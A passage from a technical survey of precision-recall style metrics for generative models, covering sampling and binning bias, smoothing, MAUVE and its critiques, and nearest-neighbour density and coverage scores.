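Sampling causes the opposite error. Suppose P and Q are identical, with 1,000 equally likely outcomes, and we draw a sample of 1,000 from each. Each outcome has about a 37% chance of being absent from a sample, so about 37% of the probability lies on outcomes that the sample doesn't contain. Statisticians call this the missing mass. If we treat unseen outcomes as impossible, about 37% of a perfect model's output appears to lie outside the real distribution, and the model appears to miss about 37% of the real data.

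The table shows the average results for this perfect model at three sample sizes. The true values are 1 in the first two columns of results and 0 in the last.

| Samples from each distribution | Maximum precision and recall | Precision and recall at t = 1 | Frontier integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.034 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.003 |

With 10,000 samples, hardly any outcome is missing, but the precision at t = 1 is still 0.82. The counts vary by chance, so one sample may contain an outcome 7 times and the other 13 times. Every such difference lowers the estimate, whichever sample has the higher count.

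Djolonga and colleagues illustrate both errors with a pair of one-dimensional distributions. With too few bins, the estimated curves looked better than the true curves. With too few samples, they fluctuated and could look much worse. Adding bins reduces the first error but increases the second, because each bin then has fewer samples.

### How many bins to use

Liu and colleagues put limits on both errors for the frontier integral, the average cost along the divergence frontier. With n samples from each distribution and bins that achieve the 1/k rate, they prove that

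average error ≤ C × [ ( √(k/n) + k/n ) ln n + 1/k ]

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on P or Q.

The √(k/n) term comes from sampling error in the bins. The estimated probability of a bin with true probability p is typically off by about √(p/n), and the sum of these errors over k bins is largest, at √(k/n), when the bins are equally probable. The k/n term bounds the missing mass, because each bin contributes p(1−p)^n to it on average, which is never more than 1/n. The factor ln n arises because the formula for the frontier integral is steep near zero and the smallest non-zero share in a sample is 1/n. The last term, 1/k, is the binning error.

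Liu and colleagues treat the unseen outcomes separately. A simpler argument would give a bound that depends on the smallest probability in P, which is useless for distributions with long tails of rare outcomes. They also prove a similar bound for the divergence frontier, but only for mixtures R_λ with λ between some λ₀ and 1 − λ₀. This bound grows in proportion to 1/λ₀, so it gives no guarantee at the ends of the frontier, where KL can be infinite.

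To find a good k, ignore the logarithm and assume that k is smaller than n, so √(k/n) is larger than k/n. More bins increase √(k/n) and decrease 1/k. The two are equal when

√(k/n) = 1/k, so k³ = n and k = n^(1/3)

Both terms are then n^(−1/3), and halving them takes eight times as many samples.

Evaluators use far more bins than this. Pillutla and colleagues use 500 bins for 5,000 texts and 1,000 bins for 50,000 images, though the cube roots of those sample sizes are only about 17 and 37. The theory doesn't rule this out, because it determines how k should grow with n but not the constant factor. But 500 bins leave an average of only ten texts per bin. If the bins were equally likely, a perfect model would have an estimated precision of about 0.82 at t = 1, as in the table.

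Pillutla and colleagues defend large k by arguing that real data is uneven. The √(k/n) term is a worst case, and a more exact version replaces √k with the sum of √p over the bins, where p is each bin's probability. For 500 equal bins, this sum is 22.4. If the probability of the l-th bin is proportional to 1/l², the sum is 5.3, about the same as for 28 equal bins. K-means also isn't guaranteed to have a binning error that shrinks like 1/k, so it may need more bins than the ideal scheme.

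The bias matters less for ranking models, because it is similar for every model if the evaluator uses the same n and k. Pillutla and colleagues therefore recommend relative comparisons and attach little meaning to absolute scores.

### Correcting for unseen outcomes

Smoothing is a way to stop treating unseen outcomes as impossible. The Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator adds ½ to the count in every bin before converting counts to shares:

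estimated probability = (count + ½) / (n + k/2)

In the example with 1,000 outcomes and 1,000 samples, every outcome has a true probability of 0.001. An unseen outcome gets an estimate of 0.00033 instead of zero, and an outcome that appears twice gets 0.00167 instead of 0.002. Each estimate moves a third of the way towards a uniform distribution, which helps here because the true distribution is uniform.

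The Good-Turing method estimates the missing mass as the number of outcomes seen exactly once, divided by n. In the example, about 368 outcomes appear once among 1,000 samples, which gives an estimate of 0.37, the correct value.

To estimate whole distributions, Liu and colleagues tested a modified version. If φ_r is the number of outcomes seen r times, it replaces the count r by

(r + 1) × (φ_(r+1) + 1) / φ_r

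unless r is greater than φ_(r+1), in which case it keeps r. The results are then rescaled to add up to one. In the example, about 368 outcomes are unseen, 368 appear once, 184 twice and 61 three times. The formula gives new counts of about 1.00 for unseen outcomes and 1.01 for those seen once or twice. These are almost equal, as they should be for a uniform distribution.

Smoothing has the disadvantage of removing genuine zeros. Suppose we draw ten samples from each distribution in the five-outcome example and get exactly the expected counts. Adding ½ to each count gives P = (0.36, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12, 0.04) and Q = (0.44, 0.28, 0.04, 0.04, 0.20). Precision and recall at t = 1 rise from 0.7 to 0.76, and their maximum values both become 1. More samples would reduce the error at t = 1, but the maximum values would stay at 1 because smoothed distributions contain no zeros. An evaluator therefore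 can't read the share of invented or omitted mass from the ends of a smoothed curve.

Pillutla and colleagues measured how often bins are empty in practice. For text from GPT-2, nucleus and ancestral sampling left between 2% and 8% of bins empty, counting the bins of both distributions. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and tends to produce repetitive text, left 29% to 37% empty. Smoothing increased every MAUVE score, for example from 0.37 to 0.45 for medium GPT-2 with ancestral sampling, but did not change the ranking of models.

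Smoothing may also explain their warning that fewer than 1,000 samples make MAUVE too optimistic. The warning is surprising because missing mass would make it too pessimistic. With 500 bins, Krichevsky-Trofimov smoothing adds 250 artificial samples to each distribution, so two sets of 500 texts with no bin in common would appear to share a third of their mass. With 5,000 texts each, the false overlap would be only 5%. Using fewer bins for smaller samples would also make the scores more optimistic.

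### Testing the bound

Liu and colleagues checked their theory on artificial and real data, estimating each average error from 100 repetitions. They plotted the error against n or k on logarithmic scales, where a power law appears as a straight line, and compared its slope with that of the bound. They compared slopes rather than heights because the bound contains an unknown constant.

The artificial data consisted of 21 pairs of distributions, some uniform and others long-tailed. With 1,000 outcomes, the error fell as the sample size n grew, at about the rate of the general bound. With 20,000 samples, the general bound matched the slope of the error as the number of outcomes grew, but only when there were few outcomes. Above about 300, a more exact bound, which uses the true probabilities, matched the error better.

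For the tests on real data, they used their StyleGAN2 and GPT-2 models, with CIFAR-10 and the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-103 as P. In each case they took 10,000 real and 10,000 generated items, reduced the dimension of their embeddings and divided the resulting space into a regular grid of bins. They treated the histograms over these bins as the true distributions and drew smaller samples from them. The experiment therefore measured the sampling error but not the binning error.

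| Data | Fixed | Varied | Did a bound match the slope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | k = 128 | n | No |
| Text | k = 2,048 | n | The exact bound for small n, the general bound for large n |
| Images | n = 1,000 | k | The exact bound for large k |
| Text | n = 10,000 | k | No |

A mismatch doesn't contradict the theorem, which only gives an upper bound on the error. Pillutla and colleagues ran a similar test and again found mismatches in two of four cases. In one, with text and 64 bins, the error fell faster with n than the bound did. The perfect model shows how this can happen. When n rose from 10,000 to 100,000, its frontier integral fell by a factor of about ten, while √(k/n) falls by a factor of only about three.

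Liu and colleagues tested the choice of k on two-dimensional distributions whose true frontier integral they could compute, so this experiment did include the binning error. They formed the bins with k-means and set k to the square, cube, fourth or fifth root of n. From 10,000 samples upwards, the cube root was clearly best. At 10,000 samples it gives about 22 bins, while the square root gives 100. Evaluators use 500 bins for 5,000 texts, far more than the 71 that the square root, the largest setting tested, would give. However, text embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so an experiment in two dimensions can't settle how many bins they need.

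Smoothing generally reduced the error on both artificial and real data, and it helped most when k was nearly as large as n. Good-Turing performed well on both short-tailed and long-tailed distributions. Krichevsky-Trofimov did well on only some of them, but Liu and colleagues recommend it as a rule of thumb because it works well with many bins and remains competitive with few.

### Estimating the curve without bins

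Some methods estimate the ratio P/Q near each sample instead of sorting samples into bins. The simplest is to train a classifier to separate real from generated embeddings. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier gives a sample an 80% probability of being real, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Such estimates become unreliable when the classifier separates the two sets almost perfectly. Djolonga and colleagues add that the estimates are biased and may need large samples.

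Pillutla and colleagues compared several estimators on text from GPT-2. At their best settings, the nearest-neighbour, kernel and classifier methods produced rankings that had correlations of at least 0.95 with the k-means ranking. However, the classifier method did not reproduce people's preference for the small model over the medium one with ancestral sampling. The nearest-neighbour and kernel methods worked only after the researchers reduced the embeddings from 1,024 dimensions to fewer than 50. They recommend k-means because its results depend less on such settings.

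Sykes and colleagues estimate the whole precision-recall curve by interpreting it as the error of a test. Training a neural network for every point on the curve would take a lot of compute, so they use classifiers that only count neighbours. The nearest-neighbour version counts the real and generated samples among the known samples closest to a new one. It labels the new sample as real if γ times the real count is at least as large as the generated count. The kernel version does the same with all known samples within a fixed distance σ of the new one. For each exchange rate t, the researchers try many values of γ and take the lowest weighted error as the estimated precision.

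The nearest-neighbour estimate provably approaches the true precision on average as the sample grows, provided that the number of neighbours also grows but becomes a negligible share of the sample. The proof requires using half the data to build the classifier and the other half to measure its errors.

For kernels, they also prove a rate. Averaging over a ball of radius σ blurs the density, which causes an error proportional to σ. A smaller ball contains fewer samples, which causes random error proportional to 1/√(Nσ^d) for N samples in d dimensions. The two balance when

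σ = N^(−1/(2+d))

The error is then at most of order N^(−1/(2+d)) for any fixed t. In 10 dimensions, the bound is N^(−1/12), so halving it takes 2¹² = 4,096 times as many samples. In the 384 dimensions of the DINOv2 embeddings that Sykes and colleagues use, it would take about 10¹¹⁶ times as many.

The proof of this rate assumes that the densities are fairly smooth and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. It applies to an idealised estimator that nobody can compute in practice. For the usable classifier version, Sykes and colleagues prove only that the average bias shrinks at this rate. The result is also only an upper limit on the error, which may be smaller. Still, it gives reason to doubt that ten times more data will noticeably improve a kernel estimate in a high-dimensional space.

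The cube-root rule is independent of the dimension only because it assumes ideal bins, which are hard to find in high dimensions.

### Tests against known curves

Nobody knows the true curve for ordinary images or text, so Sykes and colleagues also tested their estimators on distributions with known formulas. They measured accuracy as the area under both the true and estimated curves divided by the area under at least one of them, so a perfect estimate scores 1.

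The first test used two Gaussians in 64 dimensions, with 10,000 samples from each. The table gives the scores of the nearest-neighbour estimator when the centres are one or three standard deviations apart.

| Neighbours | Data split in half | Centres 1 apart | Centres 3 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 100 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 4 | No | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 100 | No | 0.93 | 0.91 |

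Using 100 neighbours, the square root of the sample size, helped in every case. With 100 neighbours, splitting the data made the estimates slightly worse, although the proof depends on the split. Sykes and colleagues attribute such results to two biases that can cancel each other out. An imperfect classifier makes precision look too high, and testing it on the same samples used to build it makes precision look too low.

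A second test used the earlier mixture with four Gaussian peaks. The nearest-neighbour and kernel estimates were close to the true curve, although the kernel estimate was less accurate near the ends. A curve based on the metric of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, which estimates supports from nearest neighbours, overstated the model's quality and did not show that the model gives two of the peaks the wrong weights.

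The next experiments were closer to real images. The researchers took DINOv2 embeddings of 50,000 real faces and of faces from StyleGAN, then fitted Gaussians to them. They drew new samples from these Gaussians, so they knew the true curves, and varied the number of dimensions. The best method depended on what they compared:

| Comparison | True curve in many dimensions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real faces with generated faces | Close to zero | The support-based curve was best |
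| A distribution with itself | Perfect | The nearest-neighbour curves were much better |
| Two mixtures that share half their mass | Close to a square with its corner at (0.5, 0.5) | The support-based curve was best |

In the first comparison, the score of the nearest-neighbour estimator with split data fell from about 0.9 in two dimensions to 0.3 in 50. The support-based curve had an advantage there because the true precision and recall were very low, and it tends to underestimate both. The same tendency hurt it in the second comparison. The third comparison favoured neither methods that overestimate nor methods that underestimate, and the nearest-neighbour scores still fell towards zero as the dimension grew.

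These differences can change which of the two costs appears larger. Sykes and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 to make 40,000 images from the prompt "butterfly" (P) and 40,000 from "blue butterfly" (Q). Since Q contains mostly one colour, we would expect low recall. The support-based method gave a maximum precision of 0.65 and a maximum recall of 0.21, so the type II cost appeared larger. Coverage, a related nearest-neighbour method, gave 0.14 and 0.42, so the type I cost appeared larger. The true values are unknown, and looking at the images doesn't show which cost is larger. The images in Q varied less in colour and pose, as expected, but their backgrounds varied more than those of the blue butterflies in P, which were mostly on white.

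## MAUVE and other single-number summaries

MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, reduces a divergence frontier for text to one number between 0 and 1, the area under a rescaled version of the frontier. A higher score means the model's text is closer to human text.

### From samples to a score

The algorithm starts with the binning procedure from the previous section. With the original default settings, the evaluator takes these steps:

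1. Collect 5,000 human texts and 5,000 texts from the model.
2. Compute an embedding of each text with GPT-2 Large.
3. Reduce the number of dimensions, keeping 90% of the variance, and rescale every vector to length 1.
4. Cluster both sets of vectors together into 500 bins with k-means. Do this five times and keep the best clustering.
5. Count the texts in each bin to get one histogram for P and one for Q.
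6. For each λ on an even grid between 0 and 1, form the mixture R_λ and compute KL(Q‖R_λ) and KL(P‖R_λ).
7. Replace each divergence v with exp(−c·v), where c = 5.
8. Plot the resulting pairs, add the end points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and compute the area under the curve.

Step 7 is necessary because a frontier can extend to infinity. The exponential maps zero divergence to 1 and infinite divergence to 0, so the new curve fits inside a unit square. A perfect model has zero divergence at every λ, so its score is 1, the area of the whole square.

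In the five-outcome example, the equal mixture gave KL(Q‖R) = 0.191 and KL(P‖R) = 0.161. With c = 5, these give one point on the curve, with coordinates exp(−0.957) ≈ 0.38 and exp(−0.804) ≈ 0.45. The area under the whole curve also happens to be about 0.38.

The scale is uneven. Suppose that P and Q agree exactly on part of their mass and have nothing in common on the rest. The score then depends only on the size of the shared part:

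| Shared mass | 0% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE (c = 5) | 0.004 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.996 |

The lowest possible score is 0.004, for two distributions with no overlap. A model that reproduces half of the real data and fills the other half of its output with nonsense scores only 0.09.

### What the scaling constant changes

The constant c has a large effect on the score. The five-outcome example scores 0.925 with c = 1, 0.378 with c = 5 and 0.088 with c = 10. Pillutla and colleagues chose 5 because it gave interpretable values for both good and bad decoding methods.

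They also state that c never changes the order of the models, since exp(−c·v) always falls as v rises. This is true if one model's frontier is closer to the origin along its whole length, but the order can change if two frontiers cross. For example, suppose real pictures come in ten equally common kinds. Model A makes only five of them, equally often. Model B makes all ten, but two kinds account for 85% of its output and the other eight share the rest equally.

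| | c = 1 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.893 | 0.277 |
| Model B | 0.898 | 0.265 |

Model B scores higher with c = 1, and Model A scores higher with c = 5. A large c makes the score depend mostly on the middle of the frontier, where A is closer to the origin. A small c gives more weight to the ends, where A does badly because KL(P‖R_λ) grows without limit for a model that omits real data.

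### Tests on GPT-2 and Grover

Pillutla and colleagues tested MAUVE on four sizes of GPT-2 (2019) and the news generator Grover, all of which are now old and weak models. In the main experiment, GPT-2 received the first 35 tokens of each of 5,000 web articles and continued the text up to a length of 1,024 tokens.

For comparison, 214 crowd workers judged pairs of continuations of the same opening. They chose which continuation was more likely to be by a person, which was more interesting and which was more sensible. The continuations came from eight combinations of model and decoding method, plus the human originals, and each of the 36 possible pairings received 90 ratings. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each source a score so that the bigger the gap between two scores, the more often people prefer the higher one. The table shows the scores for how human-like the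 text was.

| GPT-2 size | MAUVE, ancestral | People, ancestral | MAUVE, nucleus | People, nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.589 | −27.5 | 0.878 | −15.8 |
| Medium | 0.373 | −30.8 | 0.915 | −3.4 |
| Large | 0.845 | −6.9 | 0.936 | 12.6 |
| XL | 0.882 | 9.0 | 0.940 | 15.7 |

Larger models generally did better on both measures, and nucleus sampling beat ancestral sampling at every size. Surprisingly, the small model beat the medium one on both measures under ancestral sampling. Human text had a rating of 47.3, which implies that people would prefer it to the best model's text about 58% of the time.

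The next table shows how closely each automatic score's ranking of the eight systems matched people's ranking. A rank correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

| Score | Human-like | Interesting | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Zipf coefficient (how word frequencies fall with rank) | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Generative perplexity | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Share of distinct four-token strings | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
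| Self-BLEU (overlap among the model's own texts) | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

MAUVE did best on all three questions, but the test covered only eight systems. Its ranking differed from people's by just two swaps of adjacent systems, and both times it put a smaller model with nucleus sampling above a larger one with ancestral sampling. People also read at most 256 tokens of each continuation, while the scores came from texts of up to 1,024 tokens.

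In 2023, Pillutla and colleagues repeated the comparison with smoothed histograms and a stricter correlation, the worst value within one standard deviation of the scores. MAUVE's correlations fell to 0.86, 0.71 and 0.76 but were still the highest.

There were no human ratings for news and stories, so the researchers instead used the accuracy of a classifier trained to separate human text from model text. Its rank correlation with MAUVE was 0.96 for news and 0.89 for stories. But for the large Grover model, MAUVE was higher with ancestral sampling (0.79) than with nucleus sampling (0.75), although the nucleus articles were slightly harder for the classifier to detect.

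Generative perplexity was least reliable for text from greedy decoding. Human text had a perplexity of 12.6 under GPT-2 Large. Text generated by GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of 1.3 with greedy decoding and 31.9 with ancestral sampling, so by this measure the highly repetitive greedy text was closer to human writing. Its MAUVE score was only 0.02, compared with 0.88 for ancestral sampling. Pillutla and colleagues also built a decoder to exploit the weakness in perplexity. It picks the first 15% of tokens at random, then chooses tokens that steer the running perplexity towards the human value. The resulting gibberish had a perplexity of 12.55, almost identical to that of human text, but a MAUVE score of at most 0.06.

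Earlier research had found that generated text becomes less coherent as it gets longer, so a good measure should give longer text a worse score. MAUVE worsened steadily with length for all four sizes of GPT-2. The Fréchet distance, computed like FID but from GPT-2 embeddings, improved with length under nucleus sampling. Generative perplexity rose and fell as length increased for two of the sizes. A score based on the probability of human text stayed constant because it uses no samples from the model.

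### Images

Pillutla and colleagues later applied MAUVE to faces from StyleGAN2-ADA, using 50,000 images, 1,000 bins and the Inception embeddings behind FID. They varied a setting, ψ, that moves the generator's internal variables towards their average when below 1 and away from it when above 1. At ψ = 0.3, the faces were good but looked very similar. At 1.2, they were varied, but some had visible distortions or parts of a second face.

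MAUVE and FID ranked the settings in the same order, from best to worst: 1, 1.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The order is sensible, but the scores don't show that the faces at 1.2 are distorted while those at 0.7 lack variety. The two measures also agreed on four generations of StyleGAN, with the newest and largest model best and the two middle ones nearly tied. These experiments therefore give little reason to replace FID with MAUVE for images.

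### What the summaries discard

Pillutla and colleagues compare three summaries of the frontier: MAUVE, the frontier integral, and the mid-point summary, which is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Lower values of the last two are better.

| Pair | MAUVE (c = 5) | Frontier integral | Mid-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-outcome example | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Pure omission | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Pure invention | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

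Like the frontier integral, the other two summaries are symmetric in P and Q, so none of the three distinguishes omission from invention. Swapping P and Q reflects MAUVE's curve across the diagonal of the square, which leaves the area under it unchanged.

The summaries differ in how much an evaluator can recover. The mid-point uses a single mixture and ignores the rest of the curve. The frontier integral is a sum over bins, so an evaluator can total the bins where the model produces too much separately from those where it produces too little. These totals are 0.06 and 0.25 respectively for pure omission, and the reverse for pure invention. MAUVE has no such breakdown, but its software also returns the curve and both histograms, which contain the missing information.

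The choice of summary hardly affected the ranking of the GPT-2 systems. MAUVE, the mid-point, total variation and the squared Hellinger distance had rank correlations of 1.0 with one another. Only the frontier integral differed, placing the XL model with ancestral sampling above the small model with nucleus sampling. Human judges ranked these two the same way, so its worst-case correlation with human judgments rose from 0.86 to 0.93.

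The symmetry matters more when a score and human readers disagree. Pillutla and colleagues describe such a case from Su and Xu (2022), who tested contrastive search, a decoding method that deterministically picks each token from fewer than ten candidates. People preferred its text to text from nucleus sampling, but its MAUVE score was lower. Pillutla and colleagues attribute this to a large type II cost, since the method can't produce the occasional surprising word. This is plausible, but the MAUVE score can't confirm it, because a type I cost would also lower the score. Pillutla and colleagues recommend MAUVE only when the goal is to match both the quality and the variety of real data, which excludes tasks such as translation, where correctness is the main concern.

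### The dispute over why MAUVE works

Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, accept that MAUVE agrees with people but argue that it is "right for the wrong reasons". In theory, it compares probability distributions over texts. In practice, it compares two histograms, and the difference between the two has an exact form:

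KL(P‖Q) = KL between the histograms + average KL within the bins

The last term is never negative, and MAUVE ignores it. To find out how much this matters, they checked whether a text's bin frequency tracks the probability that GPT-2 gives the text. The correlation was negative for all four model sizes. A simple model that predicts each word from the four before it tracked GPT-2's probability far better. They conclude that the histograms give a poor estimate of the true divergence.

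That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Binning does little harm when the texts in a bin have similar ratios P/Q, even if their probabilities are very different.

Their second experiment is more convincing. They computed five divergences, including MAUVE's area and both directions of KL, once from the simple word model and once from the clusters. All five agreed better with human judgments when computed from the clusters. Reverse KL and the Jensen-Shannon divergence did slightly better than MAUVE's area, so the success did not come from the frontier.

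In their 2023 paper, Pillutla and colleagues reply that clustering isn't the source either, because their nearest-neighbour, kernel and classifier estimates closely matched the k-means ranking without using clusters. The approach failed without learned embeddings. When they used the language models' own probabilities instead, with GPT-2 XL standing in for human text, the rank correlation with human judgments fell to 0.37, and ancestral sampling ranked above nucleus sampling.

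Much of the criticism still applies despite the reply. The perfect correlations between MAUVE and simpler divergences also suggest that the frontier adds little to the ranking. Both papers are consistent with the view that MAUVE's results depend mostly on the embedding, which means MAUVE can only detect type I or type II costs that change the embedding.

Pimentel and colleagues tested what this can miss by splitting a set of 5,000 human texts in half, altering one half and comparing it with the other. Deleting every "a", "an" and "the" barely changed the scores, and the damaged text scored better than ordinary text from GPT-2 XL. Almost nobody writes whole articles without these words, so this is a large type I cost that the scores hardly reflect. Cutting the texts to a third of their length had a bigger effect. Shuffling the words or deleting all common function words had a very large effect,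 so the embeddings do capture some grammar. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that ignoring surface details may help when all the models being compared already write grammatically, but that it also lets developers game the score.

### Sensitivity to the encoder and to chance

Replacing GPT-2 with RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words, left the ranking almost unchanged in the 2021 tests, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The scores themselves moved a lot:

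| System | GPT-2 embeddings | RoBERTa embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Small, ancestral | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Medium, ancestral | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| XL, greedy | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| XL, nucleus | 0.94 | 0.95 |

When MAUVE was computed with RoBERTa, repetitive greedy text from the XL model scored as well as ancestral text from the small model. The medium model also moved ahead of the small one, contrary to people's ratings. Part of the difference may come from text length, since Pillutla and colleagues had to cut the texts to 256 tokens for RoBERTa.

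Chance also affects the score, because k-means starts from random centres. *Lost in Interpolation*, a 2026 study of diffusion language models, found that MAUVE varied more between runs than generative perplexity did. It says this is likely in part because it used the standard software without fixing the random seed. *Learning from Context* (2026) reduces the problem by comparing every model with the same 5,120 human passages and averaging the score over three clusterings. Pillutla and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation over several runs. They add that small improvements over nucleus sampling are much harder to detect than the broad trends in their tests.

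### Use on diffusion language models

Much recent use of MAUVE is in research on diffusion language models, which start from masked or noisy text and fill in many tokens over a series of steps. Researchers usually report generative perplexity for these models and add MAUVE to make up for perplexity's weaknesses. *Planner Aware Path Learning in Diffusion Language Models Training* (2025) calls MAUVE "a most robust indicator".

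*Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation* (2026) argues that tuning the sampling settings cannot "hack" MAUVE, but the GPT-2 results don't support so strong a claim. Switching the medium model from ancestral to nucleus sampling raised its score from 0.37 to 0.92. People also preferred the nucleus text, so the higher score was justified, but a comparison can still depend heavily on sampling settings.

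The scores of these models vary widely with the task. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) tested MDLM, a masked diffusion model, on generating web text. MDLM scored about 0.010 whether it used 96 steps or 768, and a modified version scored higher at every number of steps, between 0.011 and 0.014. On the earlier scale of shared mass, 0.010 corresponds to an overlap of about 15%. All these scores are close to the minimum of 0.004, in the range that GPT-2 reached with greedy decoding.

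*Consistent Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gave MDLM half the tokens of each real text and had it fill in the rest. Its MAUVE scores on web text rose to between 0.90 and 0.96, and other models scored about the same. The paper calls this setting saturated, because half of every output is real text. On the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text, no model in the same test scored above 0.12. A MAUVE score is therefore meaningful only when compared with others from the same task and settings.

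*Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) argues that MAUVE and generative perplexity can improve even when substantial errors in the distribution remain. A diffusion model can make errors in the individual steps that turn noise into text, but both metrics measure only the finished output.

MAUVE and perplexity can also rank models in opposite orders. *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026) presents STAR-LDM, a language model that uses diffusion to plan a passage before writing it. On continuations of web text, STAR-LDM had a better MAUVE score than GPT-2 XL (0.95 compared with 0.87) but a worse generative perplexity under a Llama model (36.1 compared with 27.1). Greater variety could explain both results. STAR-LDM's output was slightly more varied on a separate measure, and variety raises generative perplexity even when the text is realistic. Less fluent writing could also explain the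 perplexity. The continuations were only 64 tokens long, and Pillutla and colleagues advise using at least 256, because MAUVE may not detect differences between shorter texts.

Outside diffusion research, *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text* (2025) uses MAUVE to compare synthetic documents, written to protect people's privacy, with the originals. It interprets a higher score as better language quality and realism. But the score would also rise if the synthetic documents covered more of the variety in the originals without becoming more realistic.

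## Precision and recall from nearest neighbours

Papers that report the two costs separately usually give a support-based precision and recall. Most use the method of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, which estimates the supports of P and Q by drawing a ball around every sample.

### A ball around every sample

An evaluator takes equal numbers of real and generated samples and turns them into embeddings. For each real embedding x, let r(x) be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other real embeddings. The ball around x has radius r(x), and all these balls together form the estimated support of P. The generated embeddings y give an estimated support of Q in the same way. Then

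precision = share of generated y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r(x) for at least one real x

recall = share of real x with ‖x − y‖ ≤ r(y) for at least one generated y

The balls are small where samples are dense and large where samples are sparse. A larger k makes every ball bigger and raises both scores. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used 50,000 images from each distribution, embeddings from the VGG classifier and k = 3, which kept the scores away from 0 and 1 in most of their tests. Researchers now use the method beyond images. *Scalable Single-Cell Gene Expression Generation with Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) applies it, also with k = 3, to generated data on gene activity in cells.

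### How one outlier changes both scores

Suppose each embedding is a single number and k = 1. The real samples are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so every real ball has radius 1 and the estimated support of P runs from −1 to 4. The model produces 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. All three lie inside the real support, so precision is 1. The balls around the generated samples have radius at most 0.3 and contain only one real sample, the 1, so recall is 0.25.

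Now the model produces a fourth sample, a very poor one at 6. Precision falls to 0.75, as it should, but recall rises from 0.25 to 0.75 because the new sample has a large ball. Its nearest generated neighbour is 5.1 away at 0.9, so the ball runs from 0.9 to 11.1 and contains the real samples 1, 2 and 3.

A real outlier inflates precision in the same way. If the real data also contains a sample at 10, its ball has radius 7 and reaches down to 3. The broken sample at 6 now counts as realistic, and precision returns to 1.

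*Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives an extreme example of this, in which a model outputs only the two training samples that are farthest apart. Both samples are real, so precision is 1. The ball around each one reaches the other and contains all the training data, so recall is very likely to be 1 as well.

The effect also appears at ordinary sample sizes. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, separated StyleGAN's most isolated images from the rest. These images had more distortions, yet adding them to the sample raised recall by more than 11% for celebrity faces and 15% for bedrooms.

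To limit the effect of oversized balls, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues discarded the half of the real balls with the largest radii when they rated the realism of single images. They kept all the balls for precision, arguing that few generated samples land in the sparse regions where the large balls are. This argument is reasonable for precision, but it doesn't help recall, because one broken generated sample can have a ball that reaches across the real data.

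### Density and coverage

Naeem and colleagues proposed a replacement for each score. Both use only the balls around real samples. With M generated samples,

density = (1 / kM) × Σ over generated y of the number of real balls that contain y

coverage = share of real x whose ball contains at least one generated sample

Density reduces the effect of real outliers because a generated sample that lies only in an outlier's ball adds 1/k to the sum instead of counting as fully realistic. Coverage avoids the problem of generated outliers because it doesn't use balls around generated samples. In the one-dimensional example, coverage is 0.5 with or without the broken sample at 6.

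These scores also have known values for a perfect model. A new sample has a k/N chance of falling in any given ball among N real samples, so it lies in k balls on average, and the expected density is 1. For coverage, take a real sample and rank all other samples, real and generated, by their distance from it. Its ball contains no generated sample only if the k closest are all real. With equal numbers of both, this has a probability of about 1/2^k, so

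expected coverage of a perfect model ≈ 1 − 1/2^k

Naeem and colleagues chose k = 5 and 10,000 samples each of real and generated data, for which their formula gives a perfect model an expected coverage of 0.969. Precision and recall have no such formula, and their values for a perfect model depend on the data. With two samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, precision was 0.68 and recall was 0.67, compared with a density of 1.06 and a coverage of 0.97.

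Density has its own weakness, because it can exceed 1. A sample near the middle of the real data can lie in many balls and make up for other samples that lie in none. In the one-dimensional example, density is 1.5 even though one sample in four is broken.

### α-precision and β-recall

In 2022, Alaa and colleagues replaced the union of balls with a single sphere. α-precision, P_α, is the share of generated samples inside the smallest sphere that contains a share α of the real data. An outlier can affect the sphere only when α is close to 1. For β-recall, R_β, they take the smallest sphere that contains a share β of the generated samples, then measure the share of real samples that have a generated sample from that sphere within r(x). A single sphere fits most data poorly, so they train a network to map the real embeddings into a roughly spherical shape.

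If the model is perfect, P_α equals α at every level. The summary score measures departures from this in either direction:

integrated α-precision = 1 − 2 ∫ |P_α − α| dα, with α running from 0 to 1

The β version has the same form. A model whose samples all lie far outside the real data has P_α = 0 and scores zero. Because of the absolute value, a model that only produces samples from the very centre of the real data, with P_α = 1 at every level above zero, also scores zero, although every sample is realistic. The integrated α-precision therefore penalises a type II cost as if it were a type I cost.

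### Symmetric precision and recall

In 2023, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed found a failure that occurs even without outliers. In their example, the real data lie on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1, and the generated data lie on the surface of a smaller or larger sphere with the same centre. The two surfaces never touch, so precision and recall should both be zero.

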